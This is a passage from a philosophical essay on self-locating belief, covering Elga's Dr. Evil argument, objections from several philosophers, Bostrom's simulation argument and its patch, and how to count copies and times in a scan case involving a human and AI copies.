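| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| I am Al | 0.1*p* | 0.9*p* |
| I am the duplicate | 0.1(1 − *p*) | 0.9(1 − *p*) |

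Any value of *p* fits the table, so Elga turns to a version in which only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes can be certain that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The argument now needs two more assumptions. The first is that waking in the coma version gives Al the same evidence about the coin as waking in the earlier version, where both wake, and then learning that the either-or statement is true. The second, called the coma premise here, is that someone who wakes in the coma version should still have a credence of 0.1 in heads. Elga's reason for the second is that Al has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss.

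The either-or statement leaves only the top left and bottom right cells of the table. Al's credence in heads, given that statement, is the top left cell divided by the sum of the two, and on Elga's assumptions this must equal 0.1:

0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)) = 0.1

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and dividing by 0.1 gives *p* = 0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*). Subtracting 0.1*p* from both sides leaves 0.9*p* = 0.9(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/2. Any chance of heads other than 0 or 1 gives the same result.

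For readers who doubt that the coma version matches the earlier one, Elga describes an intermediate case. Both people wake, and after five minutes the researchers put one of them, chosen by the coin toss, into a coma. Anyone still awake after that has learned that the either-or statement is true. Elga then shortens the delay to thirty seconds and finally to nothing. He thinks whoever stays awake should have the same credence in heads in every case.

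Elga also considers the objection to the coma premise that Al remembers being Al, so perhaps he should trust his memory and conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that Al should then wake up and announce with relief, "I made it!" Al could also have foreseen the night before that whoever woke would be confident of heads, although heads had only a 10 per cent chance. Elga also rejects a milder view, which he credits to Jim Pryor, that the memories still count for something and Al's credence in heads should be slightly above 10 per cent.

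### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accuse Elga of circular reasoning. They argue that Al's information about the coin changes when he wakes. Before he slept, he was sure that he was Al, and now he isn't. He has also learned that his identity is perfectly correlated with the coin's outcome, so any opinion he has about who he is directly affects what he should believe about how the coin landed.

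The left-hand side of the equation above shows that Al's credence in heads stays at 0.1 if *p* is 1/2, but rises to 0.5 if *p* is 0.9 and to about 0.92 if *p* is 0.99. Someone who is nearly certain that he is Al should be nearly certain that the coin landed heads, since Al wakes only on heads. The credence stays at 0.1 only if *p* is 1/2, so Elga can justify the coma premise only by assuming what he set out to prove. When Azhar and colleagues repeat the calculation without fixing *p*, they get back whatever value they put in, with no inconsistency.

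They nevertheless consider equal credence very reasonable, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. If Al has no reason to favour either identity, a credence of one half sensibly expresses that. They object that Elga treats this sensible default as a logical requirement. In their view, the volunteer in the scan case may settle on one half, but if she chooses 0.7, nobody can prove her wrong from the description of the case alone.

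Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the coma premise is credible in its own right, so we can accept it without an argument and avoid the circularity. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they do not find the premise credible in its own right.

Elga's argument is therefore not a proof, but the coin shows what a subject commits herself to by choosing unequal credences. Suppose the volunteer would give 0.9 to being the human. In a coma version of the scan case, the engineers let only one subject wake, and it is the human if the coin lands heads. If the coin had a 10 per cent chance of heads, she would have to wake up thinking it as likely as not that it had landed heads. She could also predict, the evening before, that whoever woke would think this however the coin landed. Some people will find that intolerable and will have a reason to prefer one half. Others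 will think that their memories are evidence that they are the original, and will accept that waking up is therefore evidence of heads.

### Swapping the rooms

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, derive equal credence differently. They focus mainly on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, when a measurement has two possible results, both happen, each on its own branch of the universe with its own copy of the experimenter. Each copy is unsure which branch she is on until she looks at the result.

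Sebens and Carroll's principle is that your credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on what happens elsewhere. For example, Dr. Evil's credence that he is on the moon should not depend on events in the Earth's core or on Neptune, unless those events affect either battlestation or Neptune has another duplicate of him. Sebens and Carroll think Elga takes something like this for granted when he assumes that an extra coin toss makes no difference to who Al should think he is.

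By itself, the principle seems to allow Dr. Evil any credence, as long as he keeps it when distant events change. Sebens and Carroll therefore strengthen it by adding that it doesn't matter where each battlestation is, or even when it exists. On their view, even if the philosophers announced that they would build the replica next week, Dr. Evil should still wonder which one he is in.

Suppose someone swaps the two battlestations, along with everyone in them. If Dr. Evil's credence that he was in the moon battlestation was *p*, his credence that he is in that same battlestation should still be *p* after it moves to Earth. But if the two are physically identical, the world after the swap is the same as the world before it. So his credence that he was in the battlestation on Earth must have been *p* all along. The two credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/2. Sebens and Carroll admit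 that the proof is so quick it may make readers doubt the principle.

A reader who thinks the original deserves more credence can object that the principle leaves out history. The two battlestations match in their present physical state, but only one of their occupants grew up as Dr. Evil. The principle rules out this reason for favouring the original before the proof begins.

The proof does not apply to the scan case, because a brain in a bed is not physically identical to a program on a server. Moving the bed to the server room and the server to the guest room produces a different world, and nothing follows about the credence each subject should have in the original one. If nine copies ran on identical machines, the proof would support giving those nine equal credence, but it would not determine how much to reserve for the human. To extend equal credence to the human, a subject would have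 to assume that the physical basis of a mind matters as little as its location. Elga's principle includes this assumption, but the swap does not support it.

Sebens and Carroll also reject equal credence for each copy in some quantum cases. Suppose Alice's detector has measured a particle, creating one branch for "up" and one for "down", but she has not looked at the result. Her credence in "down" should be 1/2. Bob then measures another particle on the "up" branch only, which splits that branch in two. There are now three copies of Alice, and only one is on a "down" branch, so equal credence would lower her credence in "down" to 1/3, although nothing has happened to her or her detector. Sebens and Carroll keep it at 1/2, as standard quantum theory does. They regard equal credence as a good rule for ordinary duplicates that follows from their principle, not as a basic rule of reasoning.

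### Risk and uncertainty

On the arguments so far, the subject should have a precise credence, or at least may choose one. Weatherson thinks she may not be justified in having a precise credence at all. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, as the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes did. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reasons to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Someone who wonders whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century faces uncertainty, because nothing she knows supports a particular figure. Weatherson thinks we start out uncertain and need evidence before we can treat a question as a matter of risk. A principle that moves from ignorance to a credence of exactly 0.5 treats the question as a matter of risk without that evidence.

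Weatherson's alternative represents a person's opinion by a set of probability assignments instead of one. The volunteer's credence might then be a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, both for being the human and for being the copy. She treats the two alike, as symmetry seems to require, without claiming to know that the probability is one half. With more than two candidates, Weatherson requires more than equal ranges. The set of assignments must also stay the same however the candidates are swapped.

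He uses this to resist Elga's coma premise. Suppose Mack bets on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die and backing the horse with that number. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses. Her credence that he rolled a two is 1/6. She then learns that Mack won, so he rolled a two if and only if horse two won. Since she has no idea how likely that horse was to win, she no longer has a precise credence that he rolled a two either.

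Weatherson thinks the same thing happens to Al. When he wakes in the coma version, the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his vague credence about who he is makes his credence about the coin vague too. If his credence that he is Al ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, his credence in heads now ranges from about 0.07 to 0.14. Elga was right that Al has no reason to move his credence in heads up or down, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it exactly where it was.

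Another of his objections is weaker. It is that Al has stray thoughts when he wakes, and cannot be sure he is equally likely to have them whether he is Al or the duplicate. But if their experiences really match, the duplicate has the same stray thoughts.

A volunteer whose credence that she is the human ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 has a clear reason to pay £3 for a ticket that pays £10 if she is, and to turn it down at £7, but no settled answer at £5. If she passes the dizziness test, with its likelihood ratio of 4.95, her range rises to about 0.77 to 0.88. The widest range, 0 to 1, which Weatherson also allows, is much less attractive because multiplying the odds by 4.95 leaves it unchanged. She could pass a hundred such tests without learning anything about which one she was. A narrower range avoids this, but Weatherson gives no rule for choosing one, and someone who objects to picking 0.5 out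 of ignorance might equally object to picking 0.4 and 0.6.

He also objects that equal credence fails when there are infinitely many copies. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and numbers them from zero. If Morgan gives every number equal credence, that credence must be zero, because any larger value would make the total exceed 1. But she is certain that she has one of the numbers, so her credences violate countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability that some possibility in a numbered list of mutually exclusive ones is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

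Dr. Evil then makes everyone immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years and keeps count of the wipes. Morgan wonders whether her duplicate number is at least as large as her number of wipes. If her duplicate number is 57, it is at least as large as only 58 possible numbers of wipes and smaller than infinitely many, so she should be certain that it is smaller. The same reasoning works for any duplicate number. But if she has had 68 wipes, only 68 possible duplicate numbers are smaller than that and infinitely many are at least as large, so she should be certain that hers is at least as large. This reasoning works for any number of wipes.

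Weatherson concedes that this argument is not conclusive. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave up countable additivity because it ruled out equal probabilities over an infinite list, and a defender of equal credence could do the same. She could also restrict the principle to finite cases, although Weatherson argues that the possibility of infinitely many duplicates can cause similar trouble even if it has zero probability. In the scan case, the engineers have told both subjects exactly how many copies there will be, so neither has reason to take that possibility seriously.

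### No process decides which one you are

Adlam is more permissive than Weatherson. She thinks that no credence in being a particular duplicate is better supported than any other, and that credences need only follow the rules of probability.

Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has what Adlam calls superficially self-locating uncertainty. In each possible world she wakes at only one time that morning, so she is wondering which world is actual, and facts about how long people sleep can guide her. The scan case involves pure self-locating uncertainty, because the volunteer and the copy are in the same world. One physical process produces the volunteer's morning and another produces the copy's, but no process assigns someone to be one or the other.

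This matters because we normally decide how to divide up possibilities by considering the process that produces them. Suppose someone drops a needle onto a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the needle crosses a crack about 64 per cent of the time. If every distance the needle could span across the boards is equally likely, it crosses a crack 50 per cent of the time. Nobody can choose between these answers by pure thought. Treating angles equally gives the right result when people drop the needle blindly, because such a drop favours no direction, but not when they aim at the cracks. Adlam concludes that the principle of indifference is useful for guessing at a process, and that people should check the guess by experiment. In the scan case there is no process to guess at, so there is no reason to think that one share per center is the right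 division.

Builes replies that center indifference, unlike the old principle, specifies how to divide the possibilities. Adlam answers that a principle about dice could do the same by requiring people always to treat the six faces equally, but it would be a bad principle because some dice are weighted. She also cites physicists such as Sebens and Carroll, who reject equal shares for each copy in the quantum case. If sensible people can do that, she argues, equal shares are not a requirement of reason that anyone can know in advance.

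Builes also argues that the usual reasons for favouring one hypothesis, such as its simplicity, can't favour one center over another in the same world. Adlam thinks this counts against equal credence, because equal credences reflect balanced evidence, and there is no balance to reflect when no reason could ever bear on the question. Builes's other argument is that a self-aware subject who leaned towards being the human would know that the copy also leaned towards thinking it was the human, so the two would have to disagree despite having the same evidence. Adlam replies that such disagreement is a sign of error only if there is a uniquely correct credence, which she denies.

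Adlam rejects a different step of Elga's argument than his other critics do. Azhar and colleagues and Weatherson accept that the coma version matches what Al would learn from the either-or statement, but they dispute the coma premise. Adlam grants that there is a right credence in heads in the coma version, since the toss decides who wakes. She denies that this credence determines any of Al's credences in the version where both people wake, because the two versions involve different kinds of uncertainty.

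This creates a problem in the version with a five-minute delay. Suppose Al is 0.9 sure that he is Al, and finds himself still awake after the five minutes. By his earlier credences and Bayes' rule, his credence in heads should rise to 0.5. If the right answer depends on the toss alone, as Adlam's position suggests, then his earlier opinion about who he was has no effect on his new credence. She accepts that nothing determines how to revise pure self-locating credences, but many people will be less willing to give up Bayes' rule than to give up an unequal starting credence.

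Adlam also imagines seven duplicates, each with hair a different colour of the rainbow, who must bet on their own hair colour before looking in a mirror. If the one with red hair will die soon after the experiment, they might all prefer to bet in a way that benefits the other six, who will live to enjoy their winnings. They would then act as if they had zero credence in having red hair. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, their credences reflect how much they care about one another's winnings, which rationality doesn't dictate.

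The account works well for bets that all the duplicates place the same way, but less well for Dr. Evil. He cares only about himself, and he is afraid because *he* may be in pain within minutes. How likely that is seems to matter to him, regardless of whose welfare he would choose to promote.

On Adlam's view, the volunteer and the copy may both have a credence of 0.5 or 0.99 in being the human without making a mistake in reasoning. But either would be wrong to claim that the case supports that figure over others.

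### Does the question have a probability at all?

One could go further and say that "which one am I?" has no probability at all, so the volunteer should refuse to give a number rather than choose one freely. Suppose the laboratory repeats the scan every night for a year. Its records will show how many humans and how many copies woke up, but not how often *I* was the human, and no record could. Adlam similarly argues that if we could follow one person through many experiments, we could pick her out by her history, and her uncertainty would be of the ordinary kind. In a pure case each subject has just one outcome, so the facts can never favour any credence between 0 and 1.

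Physics may not help either. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) argues that physical theories cannot always give probabilities for what every observer will see, and sometimes cannot give them for even one observer. This limit appears in ordinary duplication as well as in quantum experiments. But Jones and Müller treat it as a gap in our knowledge, and they hope for reliable predictions that a person could verify privately even if nobody else could. So the lack of a prediction from current theories doesn't show that there is nothing to predict.

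The demand for repeated trials is also too strong. If you have never looked up the trillionth digit of pi, a credence of 1/10 that it is a seven seems sensible, even though no random process chose the digit and every calculation would give the same one. Someone who denies that self-location has probabilities could answer that other digits of pi provide a track record, while pure self-location never could. This difference affects how well we can support a credence, but it doesn't show that having one is a mistake.

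Another reply, which Adlam credits to the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, considers the case where the number of simulations shrinks to zero. If you know that none of the people whose experiences match yours are simulations, you can be certain that you are not one. If there are a thousand such people and just one is a simulation, it seems that you should still be almost certain. It would be strange if that one simulation left you unable to say anything about how likely you are to be one.

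Adlam responds that your certainty in the case without simulations may really be certainty that no simulation could have experiences like yours. A single simulation with those experiences refutes that belief, which explains why the certainty disappears instead of falling slightly. But in the case without simulations, you were also certain that you were not a simulation, because this follows directly from what you know about the people who match you. This second claim is the one you would care about, and Adlam gives no reason to think that your confidence in it should disappear too.

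The dizziness test also bears on the view that "which one am I?" has no probability beforehand. Suppose both subjects take the test, their results are independent, and an engineer announces that exactly one of them felt dizzy. A human feels dizzy with probability 0.99 and a copy with probability 0.2, so the probability that only the human felt dizzy is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and the probability that only the copy did is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The odds are therefore 396 to 1 that the dizzy one is the human. Even someone who holds this view can accept these odds, because "the dizzy one is the human" is an ordinary claim about the world. A subject who feels dizzy can then conclude that she is almost certainly the human.

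A subject who uses Bayes' rule will reach odds of 396 to 1 only if she starts at even odds. If she starts with a credence of 0.9 that she is the human, she will end with odds of 3,564 to 1. This is Elga's coma argument with a dizziness test in place of the coin, and Azhar and colleagues could object to it in the same way. Still, anyone who thinks the test's error rates should determine the odds has a reason to start at one half. Starting elsewhere requires a reason for letting an initial opinion override those error rates.

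## If AI copies outnumber the human, are you probably an AI?

Center indifference gives equal credence to any two candidates who live in the same world and fit the subject's evidence. If there are *n* AI copies and one human, the *n* + 1 credences are equal and add up to 1, so each subject's credence in being the human should be 1/(*n* + 1). Feeling dizzy in the spinning test multiplies a subject's odds of being the human by 4.95, and the last column of the table shows her credence after that change.

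| Number of AI copies | Credence in being the human | Credence in being an AI copy | Credence in being the human after feeling dizzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.005 |

With two or more copies, every subject should think that it is probably an AI. The volunteer should think so too, even though she is human. This is a drawback of the rule, but if all ten subjects in the nine-copy version believed they were the human, nine of them would be wrong.

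Someone might give a credence of one half to being the human, however many copies there are, because only the human has a living brain, and divide the rest equally among the copies. Suppose there are 999 copies, and the engineers hold a fair lottery among the thousand subjects and wake only the winner. As in Elga's coma argument, a subject who would have given one half to being the human if everyone had woken must now give one half to the human having won the lottery. Elga's critics can reply as before, but here the subject's opinion about who she is would have to raise her credence that the human won from the known chance of 0.001 to 0.5.

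### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument is the best-known use of this kind of reasoning. Nobody has told us that copies of us exist, so Bostrom tries to work out what fraction of people with experiences like ours are simulated.

He calls a civilisation posthuman once it has developed the technologies that we can already see are physically possible, including powerful simulation. An ancestor simulation is a simulation that such a civilisation runs of its own history, or a variation on it, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. For every *H* people who live unsimulated lives, there are then *pNH*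 simulated people:

simulated fraction = *pNH* / (*pNH* + *H*) = *pN* / (*pN* + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and each of those runs 100,000 ancestor simulations, *pN* is 1,000 and the simulated fraction is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. This is almost the same as the proportion of AIs in the scan case with 999 AI copies.

Bostrom thinks *N* could be far larger than that. He estimated that a technologically mature civilisation with the resources of one planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If so, the formula gives the argument's three possibilities: *p* is extremely small because nearly all civilisations like ours die out early, *N* is small because hardly any posthuman civilisations want to run many ancestor simulations, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

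The third possibility is about a population. To reach a conclusion about you, Bostrom relies on what he calls the "bland" principle of indifference, under which your credence that you are simulated should match the fraction of the population that is simulated, if you have no other relevant information. With the figures above, you should be 99.9 per cent sure that you are simulated.

The bland principle covers more cases than center indifference does. Builes notes in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024) that Bostrom applies it both to simulated minds exactly like ours and to minds that are merely similar, and that center indifference may not directly apply to the merely similar ones. The principle is also loosely worded, which makes it hard to assess. Weatherson sets out five readings and thinks that none of them supports the argument. He thinks two are false and two do not lead to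 the conclusion. The fifth needs a further premise, that our evidence favours neither answer, which he disputes.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns a "substantial probability" to our being simulated but prefers not to name a number. He rejects the charge that the argument undermines its own evidence. He also observes that many people accept the argument and find it obvious which of the three possibilities is true, but disagree about which one, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

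If you accept center indifference, you cannot consistently believe both that most people with your evidence are simulated and that you are an ordinary human. Dogramaci and colleagues point out that you could keep the second belief by rejecting the theory that predicts so many simulations, but this has odd results. If people began to develop a technology for keeping deceived brains in vats, someone determined to avoid scepticism might have to be very confident that the technology would run into problems or that humanity would end first, even if the work was going well. A volunteer who reasoned this way would doubt that the engineers had started the copies, even though she had strong reason the evening before to expect that they would.

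### The mistake in the formula

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrects an error in the original formula, which uses one average population, *H*, for every history. An ancestor simulation contains only as many people as the history it reproduces. If the civilisations that run simulations had unusually short histories beforehand, their simulations would contain fewer people than the formula predicts.

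Suppose only two civilisations ever exist. The first dies out after 198 billion people have lived in it. The second becomes posthuman after 2 billion people and then simulates its history ten times. Half of all civilisations become posthuman, so *pN* is 0.5 × 10, or 5, and the formula gives a simulated fraction of 5/6, or 83 per cent. But there are 20 billion simulated people and 200 billion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction is about 9 per cent. Bostrom and Kulczycki show that, with more extreme numbers, all three of the argument's possibilities could be false at once.

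They offer two repairs and think either is enough. The first assumes that civilisations that never run many simulations do not have vastly larger populations than those that do. Their populations can be up to a million times larger, because posthuman civilisations could run so many simulations. Suppose each simulating civilisation ran a trillion simulations, and each non-simulating one was a million times as populous. The simulated fraction would fall below 99 per cent only if there were more than 10,000 non-simulating civilisations for each simulating one. In that case, nearly all civilisations would either die out early or decline to run many simulations, which are the argument's other two possibilities.

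Bostrom and Kulczycki also argue that the gap is unlikely to exceed a factor of a million. About 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far. If simulating civilisations typically begin with about that many people, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion for the gap to be that large. A population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many, and a species would probably have died out or become posthuman long before then.

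The second repair counts only people in a position like ours. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Suppose you are number one billion on this list. Any history with such a processor and at least a billion people contains exactly one person with that rank, however many others it contains. In the example with two civilisations, if both invented the processor, ten people with your rank are in simulations and two are outside them, so the simulated fraction is 10/12, or about 83 per cent. The faulty formula gave the same figure, but for everyone rather than for people who share your rank.

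*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* claims that both repairs contain serious errors, found during an attempt to write the arguments in formal logic, and that the corrected versions are much less impressive. It also argues that vague words for large and small quantities make the original versions sound stronger than they are. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, states the conclusion directly as a claim about a ratio: either simulated beings of certain types do not greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated. He prefers arguments for this that do not depend on estimates of how much computing power advanced civilisations will have.

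### What counts as one copy?

The answer in the second repair depends on who is counted. So does the answer in the scan case, even for subjects who know exactly what the engineers did. The table gives the credence in being the human for four versions of the case, each with two ways of counting.

| What the engineers do | One way of counting | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Replay one copy's first minute until it has had it ten times | 1/2, by persons | 1/11, by moments of experience |
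| Run one copy through the morning at ten times normal speed | 1/2, by experienced time | 10/11, by clock time |
| Run one program on two separate computers | 1/2, if the computers share one experience | 1/3, if each has its own |
| Run nine copies together on one day next year | 1/10, if later copies count | 1/2, if only the present exists and both days are equally likely |

In the first version, the engineers return the copy to its starting state after each minute, so it never remembers the earlier ones. The human lives through the minute once. Counting persons gives two candidates. But a center is a person at a particular time, so under center indifference there are eleven, ten for the copy and one for the human.

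Counting moments gives the same answer whether the engineers call the ten runs one copy or ten. Someone counting persons would have to choose between a 1/2 and a 1/11 chance of being the human based on that label, even though resetting and restarting a program involves the same steps as starting a new copy from the saved scan. Counting persons still has some appeal, since it seems strange that the engineers could make you more likely to be the copy just by waking the same copy again.

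Counting moments requires deciding what one moment is. Dogramaci and colleagues note that even one person plausibly has infinitely many time slices, so a subject can't just count them. She can compare lengths of experience instead, as the table does with minutes. Bostrom suggests something similar for an infinite universe, where the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is undefined. He would take the fraction of experiences of a given kind inside a sphere and find the value it approaches as the sphere grows.

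If lengths matter, speed might too. A copy that runs at ten times normal speed experiences an hour in six minutes. Weighting by clock time gives a credence of 10/11 in being the human, because the human's hour lasts ten times as long as the copy's. Weighting by experienced time gives 1/2, because each experiences one hour.

Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* discusses the possibility that digital people will experience far more subjective time than we do in the same objective time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the duration of a pleasure or pain should be measured in subjective or objective time. Both works are about how good or bad experiences are, and the right measure for welfare need not be the right one for credence.

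There is a good reason to reject clock time as the measure for credence. It would let the engineers make a subject almost certain of being the copy by running the program slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, the copy's morning would last a thousand times as long by the clock as the human's, so each subject would have to give a credence of 1,000/1,001 to being the copy. Yet the program would go through the same steps, and the copy would notice no difference. Pausing the program for long periods, during which the copy experienced nothing, would have the same effect on credence.

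If we weight copies by their experiences, a fast copy counts for more only if it repeats the stretch that matches the human's. If the engineers reset it every six minutes for an hour, it has the same subjective hour ten times, and the credence in being the human falls to 1/11. If they let it keep running, its second subjective hour contains experiences the human hasn't had yet. A subject who remembers waking twenty minutes ago knows she isn't in that second hour, so it doesn't add to the experiences she could be having now.

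### One program on two computers

Suppose there is one human, and the engineers run the copy's program on two identical computers that receive identical input, so both go through the same sequence of states. If the computers produce two subjects, each subject should assign a probability of 1/3 to being the human. If they produce only one, the probability is 1/2.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. The opposing view, Unification, is that they have one experience with two physical bases. He separates this question from how many persons there are, because one person might have two identical experiences at once. Like the scan case, the table is based on the assumption that each separate experience has its own subject.

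One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so nobody could object to the copying on the grounds that it caused more pain. Bostrom strengthens the argument by supposing that the universe is infinite, as he thinks it may well be. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly occur somewhere whatever we did, so if Unification were true, we could never add any pain or pleasure to the world.

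Another argument against Unification is that it would undermine evidence from measurements in a universe large enough to contain every possible observation. In such a universe, some people would see an instrument give a misleading temperature of 3.1 kelvin for the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, even if the true temperature was about 2.7. Our own reading of 2.7 would normally still be evidence, because far more observers would see 2.7 than 3.1. Unification would remove this difference by counting identical experiences as one.

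The argument from evidence assumes that credence should follow the number of observers who have an experience, so anyone who doubts this can reject the argument. The argument from pain does not depend on that assumption and is more convincing. Unification also creates a problem for a subject who hopes to use it to reduce the number of copies. If matching experiences are always one experience, then the human's and the copy's are also one, and "which one am I?" has no answer until they differ.

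If Duplication is right, we still need to know when one computer becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious program. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and every other component, then pulls the halves apart to make two complete computers. Bostrom argues that the second experience begins when the insulation is added, and that pulling the halves apart only adds distance. Before the insulation goes in, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would send current through the lower half, so the halves work as one system. Afterwards, each half would respond separately if it received different input.

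So in the scan case, the amount of hardware doesn't determine the number of copies. If the engineers doubled every component but joined the outputs again after each step, there would still be one copy, and the subject's credence in being the human would be 1/2. If they ran two independent computers, there would be two copies, and the credence would be 1/3. The subject couldn't tell which arrangement the engineers had chosen without asking about the wiring.

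Some arrangements fall in between, such as leaky insulation that lets signals through at random. Bostrom argues that some of these systems have a fractional number of identical experiences. If the engineers ran one and a half copies, 1/(*n* + 1) would give a credence of 0.4 in being the human. It is hard to say, though, what being the half copy would be like. Center indifference compares whole candidates, so a subject would also need a rule for weighting fractional ones.

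### Copies that exist only later

In the simulation argument, the ancestor simulations run long after the history they reproduce. Bostrom grants that we may live before any of the simulated people exist, but replies that the simulated people can't tell which generation they are in either. If everyone with experiences like ours guessed that they lived before the simulations, almost everyone would be wrong.

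This reply gives equal weight to people who live at different times. Builes argues that whether we should do this depends on our view of time. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things all exist, and that "now" is like "here", which refers to wherever the speaker is. Presentists hold that only present things exist. Center indifference applies to candidates in the same possible world, and Builes takes a possible world to be a way all of reality could be. For an eternalist, a human today and a copy next year are both parts of reality, so they deserve equal credence. For a presentist, reality never contains both of them, so center indifference doesn't apply to them.

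Builes gives an example with three matching people. At one time there is a single room, labelled 1 on the outside, and later there are two, labelled 1 and 2. Each person knows all this but can't see the label. An eternalist should have a credence of 2/3 that her room's label is 1, since this is true of two of the three people. A presentist first needs a credence for each time. If she gives each time one half, her credence in label 1 is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4.

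Builes concludes that one of these people could test theories of time by walking outside. If eternalism were true, she would see a 2 with probability 1/3. If presentism were true, the probability would be 1/4, assuming she split her credence evenly between the times. If she had thought the two theories equally likely, seeing a 2 should raise her credence in eternalism from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 0.57.

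Builes thinks that settling the matter by limiting the principle to people who exist at the same time, whichever theory of time is true, would be as arbitrary as limiting it to people on the same planet. The limit would also be unclear in some cases, because in special relativity two distant events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another. Like Elga, he refuses to extend the principle to people in other possible worlds.

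Suppose the engineers keep the volunteer's scan for a year and then start nine copies, each with a simulated version of this morning. When the volunteer wakes today, no copies are running. If she is an eternalist, she should have a credence of 1/10 in being the human. If she is a presentist, center indifference leaves her free to be confident, or even certain, that it is today, and so that she is the human. But the copies will remember being presentists, and next year they can be just as confident in the mistaken belief that they are the human.

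A presentist who finds such confidence unreasonable might divide her credence equally between the two days, which gives 1/2 for being the human. Her credence then depends, oddly, on the engineers' schedule. If they start the nine copies on nine different days next year instead of all on the same day, there are ten possible days and her credence falls to 1/10, even though the copies and their mornings are the same in both plans. An eternalist gives 1/10 either way.

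Builes points out that presentism, the view that only the present exists, gives us a way to resist the simulation argument, since the argument infers what is probably true of our minds from what is true of most minds throughout history. This reply doesn't work when the copies run at the same time as the human, as they do in the usual scan case. A presentist also still needs some rule for assigning probabilities to different times. If O'Leary wakes in the trunk of his car and doesn't know whether it is one or two o'clock, it would be strange for him to be certain that it is one just because nothing exists at two.

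### Do most minds know where they are?

A different reply to the simulation argument is that people who make minds usually have a reason to let them know where they are. A mind that manages a factory or does research needs accurate information about its surroundings, and it may take about as many resources to run as one that falsely believes it is living in the distant past. It is not obvious why future civilisations would spend most of their resources on deceived minds. Even if each one needed few resources, that alone would not be a reason to make them, because civilisations could do countless other things that need few resources and will do only some of them. So even if most future minds are programs, most minds may be right about where they are.

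To judge whether you are simulated, you need the fraction of simulated minds among those that seem to be where you seem to be. You can rule out being a program that knows it is managing a factory in the far future, because it doesn't have your evidence. Suppose that, for each person who really lived before simulations were possible, later civilisations make a million minds, and that only one in 10,000 of these falsely seems to live in that early period. Nearly all minds then know where they are, but there are 100 deceived minds for each person who really lived then, so 99 per cent of those who seem to live in the early period are mistaken.

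The reply works better if deception is rarer. If one later mind in a million is deceived, there are as many deceived minds as people who really live in the early period. If it is one in a billion, only about 0.1 per cent of those who seem to live in that period are mistaken. The reply therefore works only if there is reason to think that deceived minds are rare compared with the people whose lives they seem to be living, which is a much stronger claim than that most minds are well informed. Having "only a few" simulations may not be enough either, since 100 full simulations of a single real history would make 99 per cent of its apparent inhabitants simulated.

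This is an objection to the number of deceived minds, not to center indifference or the bland principle. Bostrom could treat it as support for his second possibility, that posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many ancestor simulations. The volunteer can't use it, because the engineers set out to make all ten subjects' mornings match and told everyone how many copies there would be. But suppose the engineers had instead announced beforehand that eight of the nine copies would see the word "program" on the ceiling when they woke. A subject who saw a blank ceiling would know that she was either the human or the one remaining copy, and her credence in being the human would be 1/2 instead of 1/10.

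## What if the number of AI copies is unknown?

Center indifference settles how to divide credence among the candidates in one world, but not how to weigh a world with many candidates against a world with few. Suppose that once the volunteer is asleep, the engineers toss a fair coin, then start nine AI copies if it lands tails and none if it lands heads. Whoever wakes in the morning remembers this plan but doesn't know how the coin landed. She is certainly the human if it landed heads, while center indifference gives her a credence of 1/10 in being the human if it landed tails. Her overall credence in being the human therefore depends on her credence in heads, and philosophers disagree about what that should be when she wakes.

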